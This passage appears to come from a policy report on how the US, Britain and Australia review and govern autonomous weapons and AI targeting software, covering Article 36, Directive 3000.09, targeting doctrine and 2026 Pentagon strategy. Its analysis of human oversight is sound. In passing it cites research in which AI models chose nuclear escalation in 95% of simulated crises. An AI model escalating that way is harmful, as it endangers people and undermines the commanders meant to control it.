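Unlike a shell, a drone's recogniser may change several times within months of passing review, and an update can make the weapon worse while seeming to improve it. The recogniser described earlier detects 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones. If an update raised those figures to 99% and 4%, the recogniser would miss only a fifth as many military vehicles. But in an area with 20 military and 400 civilian vehicles, it would make about 16 wrong detections instead of 8, and the share of detections that are correct would fall from 70% to 55%.

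Article 36 applies to "new" weapons without defining the word. Reviewers commonly treat a modified weapon as new if the change alters what it does or the harm it may cause. This test is sensible, but it depends on somebody noticing that an update has had this effect. A workable compromise is for lawyers to approve a range of performance, such as no more than 2% wrong flags on a fixed set of test images, and for engineers to send back any version that falls outside it for another review. This would not help if the enemy changed its behaviour while the software stayed the same, for example if an army began hiding its launchers in milk tankers.

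Somebody therefore has to monitor the weapon after it enters service. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets. Three of the ten could not answer the basic question of whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the answers of ten officials cannot be generalized to all 300 projects.

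It is unclear whether Article 36 applies to decision-support software. Software like Maven does not fire anything, and armies do not send maps, binoculars or weather forecasts for legal review, although all of them inform attacks. But "means or method of warfare" is broader than "weapon", and a program that nominates buildings for bombing has more influence on who dies than most fuses do. The best place to draw the line is probably between software that supplies general information and software that proposes a particular target or attack, because a systematic error in the second kind leads more directly to strikes on the wrong people. The treaty does not make this distinction, so each state decides for itself which software to review, and it can review more than the treaty requires.

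A review of such software also has to cover its users. With the original recogniser, the careful analyst described earlier raised the share of correct detections from 70% to 90%. A hurried analyst who rejected only two of the eight wrong detections would raise it to 76%. A reviewer who tested the software alone would record 70%, which is lower than the result with either analyst.

Tests therefore need ordinary crews working at a realistic pace with some misleading information. Before Patriot shot down the F-18 in 2003, a radar test might have revealed that interference could create a false missile track. Only a test with a crew and a headquarters, both following the new standby procedure, could have shown what would happen when an officer ordered the launchers made ready.

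### What Directive 3000.09 covers

American policy covers software changes and operators at some length but barely covers decision-support software. The latest public version of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced one from 2012. The directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or not, from design to use. It excludes cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions and any system that is not a weapon.

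The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system selects its own targets, even if it is "operator-supervised", meaning that operators can end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected.

A specific target group is a discrete set of objects, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A type of target does not qualify, even one as narrow as a single model of tank. An operator has therefore selected the targets when telling a weapon to attack five tanks in a particular column, but not when telling it to attack any tank of a given model within ten kilometres.

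Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends partly on how a unit plans to use it, not on whether anyone controls it in flight. A "fire and forget" missile, which finds its target after launch, can be semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the seeker, when it switches on, will find only the targets the operator chose. If the crew fired the same missile from much further away, it might not qualify, because other vehicles could drive into the seeker's view before the missile arrived.

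### Why the directive has no general human-in-the-loop rule

Designers of both kinds of weapon must make sure that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive also defines weapons that attack without further human input and sets out how officials may approve them, so it would make little sense to read this requirement as a rule that a human must stay in the loop, though people sometimes describe it that way.

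The standard also does not specify when the judgement must be made. Officials reviewing a design check whether it leaves room for human judgement in the "planning and employment processes" for the weapon. A commander who chooses the type of target, the area and the duration before launch could therefore meet the standard without seeing any of the targets.

This flexibility is useful because weapons differ in how fast they must fire. A gun that protects a ship from missiles may have only seconds, and a rule that made it wait for a sailor's approval could get the crew killed. A weapon that searches for vehicles on land often has time to wait. A single fixed rule would be dangerous for the ship or too lax on land. But the directive does not define "appropriate", and its standard is so adaptable that it is difficult for any weapon to fail.

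Some other requirements are firmer. The weapon must complete its engagements within a time and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must break off or prompt for more input. The interface must make clear which actions are the operator's and which are the system's, and trained operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements do not limit the area or time the commander may choose, so a weapon that stays within a badly chosen area and time still complies.

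### Testing

The directive requires realistic tests against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour, check the weapon's resistance to cyberattack, and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram any AI in it. These requirements apply however the department buys the weapon, even if it buys it quickly.

The 2023 text of the directive has several provisions on testing AI, so NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* goes too far when it describes the directive as not covering specific testing protocols for AI. However, the provisions contain no pass marks. The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but does not itself set an acceptable rate of wrong detections.

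It requires designers to reduce the probability and consequences of "unintended engagements" to "acceptable levels", not to zero, while still meeting the mission's objectives. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, and it includes unacceptable collateral damage. The definition of failure usefully includes human error and poor interaction between people and machines, as well as jamming, decoys and faulty code. By this definition, what happened to the F-18 in 2003 counts as a failure, even though the launcher worked.

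Changes made after the first operational tests must go through "appropriate" testing to confirm that they have not degraded critical safety features. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office oversees realistic testing across the department, decides much of what this testing involves. The director can order additional tests for each new operating state, meaning a condition or mode that the system can enter. If a change alters how the system moves between states, the whole system may need testing again. The office may struggle to do this work. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

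Before fielding a system, officials must verify that the interface, doctrine, tactics and training "have been demonstrated" to allow human judgement. The services must also certify that operators have learned what the system can do. These rules are demanding if officials take the word "demonstrated" seriously, because they would then want results from real crews. If an analyst accepted most of the machine's mistakes in a trial, that would be evidence against fielding it, even if the software had met its specification.

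### The senior review

Most autonomous weapons need two approvals from senior officials in the department. Three officials must agree before formal development starts: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the second most senior American officer. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve the weapon again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

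At the first review, reviewers examine the design and plans. They verify that the weapon can stay within limits of time and area, that its design and intended use account for risks to non-targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review. At the second, they need evidence that the tests, training and safeguards exist, that someone will monitor changes in the environment and in the data the weapon receives, and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct bad behaviour. The full legal review must also be complete by then.

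A working group supports the three officials. Its members represent the under secretaries, the general counsel, the chief AI officer, the testing director and several parts of the Joint Staff, including the chairman's legal counsel. They must be federal employees or serving members of the armed forces, so a manufacturer's staff cannot join the group.

Engineers can build and try out early versions of a system without senior approval. The first senior review comes before formal development, which begins only after a preliminary design review, or a comparable milestone in a large programme. Fielding means operational use, so tests, exercises and experiments do not count, but a prototype that a unit takes to war does.

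An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. This rule deals with changing software better than Article 36 does, because it covers changes in the weapon's surroundings as well as its code. But whether a review is needed can depend heavily on how "substantially" is interpreted. The service that owns the weapon has to submit it for review. It can ask the working group whether a review is necessary, but the directive does not require it to ask.

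Outsiders cannot judge how strict the process is because they don't know how many weapons the officials have approved, rejected or sent back. The Pentagon repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons in connection with the process, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes much the same silence.

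### Exemptions and the waiver

The directive exempts four groups of weapons from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed craft
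- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against equipment

The two defensive exemptions cover only weapons that select and engage equipment (materiel), not people. Weapons in all four exempt groups must still meet the standard on human judgement and pass tests and a legal review. Officials should also record why a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding.

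The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) did not include the exemption for defending uncrewed craft. The case for this exemption is weaker than the case for exempting the defence of crewed ships. Letting a machine fire at an incoming missile may save hundreds of sailors on a crewed ship, but on an uncrewed boat it may save only the boat, and a mistaken shot could still kill the crew of a passing aircraft.

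In cases of urgent military need, any of the officials involved in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive them. The 2012 version did not allow a waiver of the legal review. The 2023 version drops that exception, but this probably changes little, because the services must still ensure that legal reviews take place under a separate paragraph that the waiver does not cover. The waiver also does not cover the testing rules or the general standard on human judgement. It removes the senior officials' check that a weapon meets these requirements. Congress has legislated on notification of waivers in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

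### Two systems under the directive

Suppose an air base has a new gun that shoots down incoming missiles while an operator watches, ready to stop it. Suppose the Army also wants a drone that spends two hours looking for one model of rocket launcher inside a set area, with no radio link that an enemy could jam.

| Question | Missile defence at the air base | Vehicle-hunting drone |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects each target? | The system | The drone; the commander sets only the type, area and duration |
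| Can an operator intervene after activation? | Yes | No |
| How does the directive classify it? | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | Autonomous weapon without operator supervision |
| Does it need the senior review? | No, because it defends a base with personnel against missiles that arrive in seconds | Yes, before formal development and again before fielding |
| Does it need tests, trained operators and a legal review? | Yes | Yes |

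The exemption for the gun depends on the operator being able to intervene before unacceptable damage occurs. If missiles arrive so fast that the operator can only watch, the supervision is nominal and the gun arguably should not qualify. This matters because Patriot shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 while doing similar work. The exemption reflects how urgent the defence is, and it is a poor guide to how likely a mistake is. It also covers only the use that officials had in mind, so a commander who moved the gun forward to attack enemy aircraft over enemy territory would need specific approval.

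Checks on some base defences are also getting faster. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on weapons that shoot down or disable drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should review such weapons within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Hegseth later issued a corrected copy (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*), so some details of the first version may no longer apply. Ten days should be plenty for a familiar kind of jammer but could be very little for a gun with a new recogniser, although the 10 days start only when the lawyers have the test results.

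The drone qualifies for none of the exemptions. "One model of rocket launcher" is a type of target, not a specific target group, so no operator has selected the targets. The senior officials would therefore have to decide how the drone can meet requirements that seem to assume a link to an operator. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, include the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but nobody can send this drone a command after launch. A timer, a boundary and an automatic shutdown might be enough, because the directive lets a weapon that cannot stay within its limits break off the attack by itself instead of asking an operator. These measures would not stop the drone from attacking the wrong lorries within its boundary and time limit.

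The officials would also have to consider where the Army meant to use the drone. A recogniser that is right 98% of the time in an area largely closed to civilians may be right only 19% of the time in a mainly civilian one. If they approved the drone for areas largely closed to civilians, using it in a mainly civilian area would substantially change its "intended operational environment" and should require a new review. A combatant commander is supposed to use a weapon only in ways consistent with its approval and testing.

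If the Army gave the drone a radio link and had an operator pick out each launcher on a screen, it would be semi-autonomous and would not need the senior review. The difficult case is a drone that works this way until it loses the link and then chooses its own targets. The 2012 version expressly barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from doing this. The 2023 version omits that rule, but a drone designed to carry on alone has an autonomous mode, and weapons with both modes need the senior review unless another exemption applies.

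### The 2026 revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, a wider order on AI in national security. It required the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. News and web searches on 6 December 2026 found no updated text and no announcement of one. The department may have missed the deadline or issued the update without publicity. Either way, the 2023 text remains the best public guide to the rules.

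Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the speed of the rewrite. Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including incidents that begin with a software recommendation. He also warned that an enemy might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause accidents, hoping that an ally would then restrict American access to its bases. A 90-day deadline is short for rewriting rules on testing. An annual review is easier to defend, because the department left the first version largely unchanged for more than a decade.

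Liang reports that a defence bill approved by the Senate Armed Services Committee in June would put the existing review process into law and spell out more of what human judgement requires. Systems would have to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene or terminate, and record how they selected targets. The department would also have to collect data on failures and near misses. Read literally, the requirements for supervision and intervention would rule out the drone with no radio link, or at least force the Army to argue that a timer counts as supervision. The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to update the directive but leave it more discretion. Congress had not passed a final bill by mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

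### Should targeting software count as part of the weapon?

The rewrite has prompted proposals to change the definitions. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argue that officials still think of an autonomous weapon as a drone or a missile. In their view, the important decisions are moving to software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and tells many drones what to strike. They would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is built into a munition or is the software commanding one.

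The directive may already cover much of this, because its definition depends on what a system does, as Bondar and Mande point out. If software chose a target and sent a drone to hit it without a person stepping in, the software and the drone together would fit the current definition. The change would help by making this explicit, so that a service could not have each drone approved as semi-autonomous and then connect them all to software that selects the targets.

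Defining the weapon to include its shared software would also make clear what needs a new review when something changes. Ukraine uses around 400 types of drone, many of which work through a shared software system called Delta. If an American force had a similar arrangement, one software update could change the behaviour of every connected drone. Under a definition tied to the drone alone, the approved weapons might appear unchanged.

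Bondar and Mande write that the directive would then cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That could include a program that schedules fuel deliveries. If senior officials had to review all such software, they would have less time for the weapons that most need their attention.

Neither version clearly covers software that recommends a target for a person to approve. Maven, which the Pentagon made a formal programme in March 2026, would stay outside the narrower definition as long as people decide on the attacks. Yet the approval may add little if the person has 20 seconds and no other information. A separate testing requirement for software that recommends targets would address this more directly than calling the software an autonomous weapon, because the test could measure how many of its mistakes real staff catch.

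Others, such as Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favour the smaller change of updating the existing definitions. What counts as an autonomous weapon matters more as general-purpose AI models enter military work. The Pentagon is not publicly known to use such a model inside an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. But a model that ranks targets in a headquarters could affect many more attacks than one inside a single drone.

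### Britain and Australia

In Britain, JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence policy on dependable AI published in November 2024, covers AI throughout defence, not just in weapons, and includes software that only advises. Teams must assess a project's ethical risks, and more serious risks need approval from more senior people. Each major defence organisation also appoints a senior officer for responsible AI. A British equivalent of Maven would therefore need an assessment under JSP 936, whereas Directive 3000.09 does not cover Maven.

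JSP 936, however, has no counterpart to the American panel for autonomous weapons. Britain relies on its general approvals, on the legal reviews that Article 36 requires of it as a party to the Protocol, and on a 2022 policy. That policy rules out weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", but people can provide that involvement by setting limits in advance, so Britain has no general human-in-the-loop rule either. British policy could allow the vehicle-hunting drone if its limits were tight enough, and officials would face much the same argument over how tight they need to be.

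Australia is also a party to the Protocol and reviews new weapons under Article 36. In 2019 it told the Geneva talks that the legal review is one of many stages in a "system of control". Design and testing come before a weapon enters service, training and rules of engagement limit its use, and an evaluation follows. This suits weapons whose performance depends on their crews, because no single check has to establish that the weapon will be safe with every unit. But it also spreads responsibility widely. If the drone's recogniser got worse after an update, the testers could expect the rules of engagement to contain the problem, while the officers writing those rules relied on test results from the old version.

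## How do strategy and doctrine divide decisions between commanders and machines?

Strategy and doctrine shape how an army uses an approved weapon. One army might use a vehicle-hunting drone only on roads it has closed to civilians, while another plans its whole defence around thousands of the same drones. Recent strategies, above all the American one, push commanders to give machines more to do, but doctrine is more cautious.

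### The case for more autonomy

Supporters usually cite speed first, and they want it for many decisions besides stopping incoming missiles. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues, 2023) describes an American plan to connect the sensors of every service and cut the time needed for combat decisions and the resulting actions from days to hours. Staffs also want help with their workload. An article in the US Army's Field Artillery Professional Bulletin argues that the groups who choose targets in a large war must process vast amounts of data, often with few people and little time.

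Deciding quickly matters more for some targets than for others. A rocket launcher may drive off ten minutes after firing, but a headquarters building will still be there hours later. Saving an hour on the decision to bomb the building therefore gains little, unless the staff have hundreds of such decisions to make.

The second argument for letting machines make more decisions is jamming. A remotely piloted drone depends on its radio link, and AI-guided drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts off the operator, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). In an answer to Parliament that appears in UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*, the British minister Luke Pollard also argues that autonomy helps forces operate where an enemy denies them access. But Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser in Ukraine, says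 in Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy* that the technology still falls short of its promise. Jamming is a good reason to let a drone finish attacking a tank that the operator chose before losing the video feed, but a weaker reason to let it search for another tank.

The number of drones also affects how decisions are divided. Adversaries together produce millions of uncrewed systems a year, and the United States has been slow to field its own, according to the memo *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) from the Department of War (the defence department's newer name). A force that launches 500 drones needs 500 pilots if each person flies one, but only 25 people if each supervises 20. If every drone needs a human decision every ten minutes, however, each supervisor has 30 seconds per decision. Autonomy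 therefore saves people only if the drones need fewer human decisions or people make them faster.

Some officials also argue that rivals will show less restraint. Semafor quotes a British defence official as saying that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting ‘responsibly’ on military AI* reports that Britain's government, in an earlier reply to a parliamentary committee, called potential adversaries "unlikely to be as responsible". This may be true, but Britain's obligations under the law of armed conflict would not change. Removing the human also may not give a rival an advantage, since a weapon that picks the wrong vehicles wastes ammunition and may hit friendly forces.

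### The case for restraint

Commanders would have reasons to limit autonomy even if no civilians were at risk, including the risk of friendly fire. The Patriot air-defence system caused two friendly-fire incidents in 2003. Ukraine and Russia both use the Soviet-designed Grad rocket launcher, so a drone that recognised a Grad perfectly could still destroy its own side's artillery. A senior American special operations officer, also quoted by Semafor, wants troops to be careful that AI "will deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered".

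Jamming can also disrupt autonomous systems. In May a Ukrainian drone mistakenly hit an oil facility in Latvia, a NATO country. One possible explanation, given in TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano*, is that Russian interference confused the drone's autonomous systems.

That kind of accident could also start or widen a war. Suppose two hostile navies patrol a strait with armed uncrewed boats that may return fire, and one boat mistakes a flare for a shot. Both flotillas could be firing within a minute, and each government would hear of an attack by the other before anyone knew about the flare. Human crews make the same mistake, but they react more slowly, and a captain can hesitate. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026) cites research in which AI chose nuclear escalation in 95% of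 simulated crises. That research concerns strategic choices, so it is more relevant to campaign-planning software than to a drone that targets lorries.

A commander can also lose control without anyone disobeying. The officer who ordered the Patriot launchers readied in 2003 was in command throughout but did not know what the order would do. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power*, see the American push for AI as a reconfiguration of decision-making authority. For example, when a staff chooses only among options a machine has ranked, the commander's formal powers stay the same, but the machine determines more of what the commander sees.

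Finally, faster software reaches wrong answers faster when its data are bad. A strike on an elementary school beside a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab killed an estimated 120 children, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) cites allegations that a US strike on a school in Iran relied on out-of-date data, and reports that an algorithm identified the target and human oversight missed the error. Several targeting experts in the Bloomberg report hope that more AI would help, for example by automatically checking against public maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review. That seems a sensible use of AI, and commanders would not have to transfer any authority to the machine.

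### Intent, rules of engagement and limits

In most Western forces, commanders delegate authority down the chain of command by giving subordinates a purpose and a set of limits. The commander's intent briefly states what an operation is meant to achieve, so that subordinates can adapt when the plan no longer fits events. The rules of engagement and the orders for that operation limit where and when they may act and what kinds of target they may attack.

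Suppose a brigade has to cross a river, and enemy rocket launchers could hit the bridge. The brigade commander's intent is to protect the crossing. One battalion's task is to destroy launchers within range of the bridge between 05:00 and 07:00, and it sends out a patrol under a lieutenant. The last vehicle crosses early, at 06:15. When the patrol finds a launcher in a farmyard at 06:30, the lieutenant knows that the bridge no longer needs protecting and can ask whether the attack is still worth the risk to the farm.

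If the battalion sends the vehicle-hunting drone instead, the drone receives the area, the time and the target type, but not the reason for them. It attacks at 06:30, after the crossing has finished. The launcher is still a military objective, but much of the advantage that justified endangering the farm has gone. More capable software might read the brigade's written orders and detect that the crossing had finished. The commander could rely on this only if tests had shown how often the software makes such judgements correctly, and only if the drone could receive news of the crossing.

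Rules of engagement also lose something when the last link in the chain is a machine:

| Rule | How the lieutenant applies it | What the drone can use |
|---|---|---|
| Stay west of the river | Reads the map and asks if friendly troops have moved | Coordinates |
| Stop at 07:00 | Stops earlier if the task is complete | A timer |
| Attack only enemy launchers | Considers markings, direction of travel and where friendly units are | A target profile, which may match launchers on both sides |
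| Be reasonably certain of the target | Weighs all the evidence and can ask for another look | A minimum confidence score |
| Ask brigade before firing near buildings | Calls on the radio | A map of buildings and an instruction to hold fire near them |
| Defend yourself | Judges whether someone is about to attack | A few detectable signs, such as an incoming missile |

Limits on area and time translate well into software, and a machine may keep to them better than a tired patrol would. Rules that depend on judgement have to be turned into numbers or lists before a machine can follow them. One such number is the confidence score the machine must reach before it acts. If an engineer at the manufacturer sets that score and nobody in the brigade knows what it is, the engineer has in effect written part of the rules of engagement.

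Commanders also cannot delegate authority they do not hold. In the example, the brigade has reserved decisions about strikes near buildings. If a battalion released a drone that could not reliably recognise buildings, the battalion would be making those decisions without the authority to do so.

The lieutenant must set the timer with particular care if the drone has no radio link. Suppose the two governments agree a ceasefire that starts at 06:00. The lieutenant hears of it by radio but cannot recall the drone, which keeps hunting until its timer runs out at 07:00. The time limit on such a weapon is therefore also the longest its commander may be unable to make it follow a new order.

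### Eighty targets an hour

A person who has the final decision may not have enough time to make it. Suppose targeting software nominates 80 targets an hour, and an analyst needs 15 minutes to verify each one properly by comparing recent images, checking lists of protected sites and looking for civilians. Verifying an hour's nominations would take 80 × 15 = 1,200 minutes, so keeping up would require 20 analysts. Four analysts would have only 240 minutes between them, or three minutes per target.

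| Reviewers on duty | Minutes per target if they review all 80 | Targets verified per hour at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 16 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 40 |
| 20 | 15 | 80 |

Even 20 reviewers are too few in practice, because nominations arrive unevenly. A queue will form whenever more than the average number come in, and the reviewers have no spare time to clear it. Filling 20 posts around the clock in eight-hour shifts takes 60 people, plus cover for illness and leave.

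If four reviewers each insisted on spending 15 minutes per target, the queue would grow by 64 targets an hour. After six hours it would contain 384, and a target added then would wait a full day. Its rocket launcher would probably have moved by that time, and somebody would have to start the verification again. The cell would be under great pressure to accept three minutes per review.

The commander has a better option if the force can't strike that many targets. With enough aircraft for 12 strikes an hour, the staff could limit its checks to the 16 most valuable nominations. If 30% were wrong, as in the mixed area described earlier, and the reviewers caught every error, about 11 would remain, almost enough for the available aircraft. The software would have given the commander a wider choice of targets without rushing anyone. It would also have determined which 64 nominations nobody reviewed,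 but that is less of a concern because the force wouldn't strike them.

High tempo is therefore dangerous more because of the number of strikes than the number of nominations. Cheap drones could remove the limit that aircraft impose on strikes. A force with 80 drones ready each hour could attack everything on the list, and the reviewers would then be the main thing slowing it down. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A reviewer with three minutes may have time to reject an obviously wrong target, but hardly enough to discover that a satellite image is ten years old.

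### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

American joint targeting doctrine sets out how the armed forces choose what to fire at. The Pentagon approved a revised version in April 2026 without announcing it. The document is unclassified, but the latest public edition dates from 2018. Bloomberg journalists reviewed the new version, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from their report in NDTV.

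A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates actions. It foresees a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Another passage goes further, stating that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

"Initiates actions" could mean sending a drone to take another picture, which few people would object to, or launching a strike. If the action is a strike, the change moves the person from in the loop to on the loop, and a shortage of reviewers lets attacks go ahead unchecked instead of preventing them. In the targeting cell above, where four people take 15 minutes to review each nomination, 64 nominations an hour go unchecked. Those 64 attacks would not happen if a person had to approve each one, but under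 human monitoring they go ahead unless somebody stops them. If nobody does and 30% are wrong, that makes about 19 mistaken attacks an hour.

The same doctrine warns against this. It says that the military "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, which the publication does not supply. An appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting adds that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking or proactive communications". Whatever tools they use, commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, and for compliance with the law of war and the rules of engagement. The revision also has new material on reducing civilian harm.

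The warnings matter, but they are much less specific than the vision. A commander learns that over-reliance is bad, but not how many targets one person may monitor or what to do when the queue grows. A limit on strikes per reviewer would be crude, but a staff could follow it.

Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The official was describing current practice and made no promise about later systems, so the statement can be reconciled with the new chapter, which describes a possible future. It is harder to reconcile with Patriot's automatic mode, unless the official did not count Patriot as AI or each launch as a critical decision.

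Directive 3000.09 still governs which weapons may be fielded, and a doctrine chapter about the future does not authorise any. But doctrine does influence what staffs practise and what services ask industry to build. The Air Force has already updated its own targeting publication to incorporate changes from the revised joint one, according to its *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026).

### The January 2026 AI strategy

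The strategy that commanders received three months earlier is much less hesitant. In a memo of 9 January (Department of War, 2026), Defense Secretary Hegseth directed the department to become an "AI-first" force and told its leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well an AI system does what its users intend. The memo does not distinguish between a payroll assistant, for which this could be a reasonable trade, and software that nominates targets, for which imperfect alignment could mean attacks on the wrong people.

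The memo's heading "Speed wins" mostly refers to how fast the department adopts and improves AI, which is a separate argument from the one for faster combat decisions. A force can buy software quickly and still give its analysts 15 minutes per target. But Hegseth's measures of success connect the two kinds of speed. He wants officials to track deployment speed, operational cycle time, use of the systems and effect on the mission, and to base future funding mainly on usage and mission impact. A targeting cell with four hurried reviewers would score better on cycle time than one whose reviewers took 15 minutes per target and rejected a third of the list. How far the measures reward hurried review depends largely on whether "mission impact" counts mistakes.

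The strategy sets up seven projects, three of them for warfighting. Swarm Forge brings elite units and technology companies together to test new ways of fighting with and against AI. Ender's Foundry builds simulations, and Agent Network develops AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Agent Network matters most for the division of decisions because it could place software at every level of the chain, from the staff officer who drafts the commander's intent to the operator who carries it out. In June the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, announced a network of agents for targeting and other work that he said would keep human judgement "at the center of every targeting decision".

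Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. Officers learn from experience where a tool goes wrong, and some of that knowledge stops applying with each new model. The memo lists testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove "blockers", and it lets a monthly Barrier Removal Board waive requirements that are not in statute. It does not explain how the board's power fits with Directive 3000.09, which is not statute but leaves waivers of its senior review to the deputy secretary.

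### Project Agincourt and the Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters for drones and robots, on 30 September 2026. He said Ukraine had shown the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The plan would combine buying and operations so that troops, engineers and companies could change equipment quickly and repeatedly. Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command. Its leaders are Owen West, who headed the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief.

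The mission of the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command, as described in a memo of 30 November, is mostly to build and sustain large numbers of affordable drones. The memo, obtained by Vincent (2026) for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, asks for a nominee to lead the command by 7 January and for the command to be operating by 1 October 2027. The June memo on uncrewed systems had already put most of these programmes under a single manager, who sets safety standards, oversees operational testing and may halt the fielding of any system as far as the law allows. The manager's authority "does not extend to the operational employment of military forces".

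The division of decisions depends more on who would command the drones in a war than on who buys them. American forces in a region normally serve under that region's commander, who would then set the area, time and target type for a drone that another headquarters had developed and updated. A specialist command could train officers to understand how target-recognition software fails, but it could also separate the people who know the error rates from those who choose where to send the drones. The manager's power to halt fielding is useful, but the same office is under orders to field the drones quickly.

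President Trump can create the command himself if he notifies Congress within 60 days, according to the National Law Review. Its four-star commander would need Senate confirmation, and the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may require legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would allow a similar Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line, career fields and authority over operational tests, but narrower purchasing powers. The House version does not. Support in the final bill appears weak, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. As a fallback, the November memo would have the defence secretary delegate whatever powers he already has.

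Money is an even bigger problem. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported in October that the start-up funds are supposed to come from a separate budget bill whose passage is in doubt. That $350 billion bill also contains $53.6 billion over five years for the Pentagon's existing autonomous warfare group, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon's $350 Billion Reconciliation Request*. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, has since said that the bill "is not going to happen" and suggested a version with about $100 billion for defence (Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill 'Not Going To Happen'*). Democrats take control of both chambers in January. A headquarters may well open on time, but with far fewer drones and powers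 than Hegseth described.

### NATO, Britain and China

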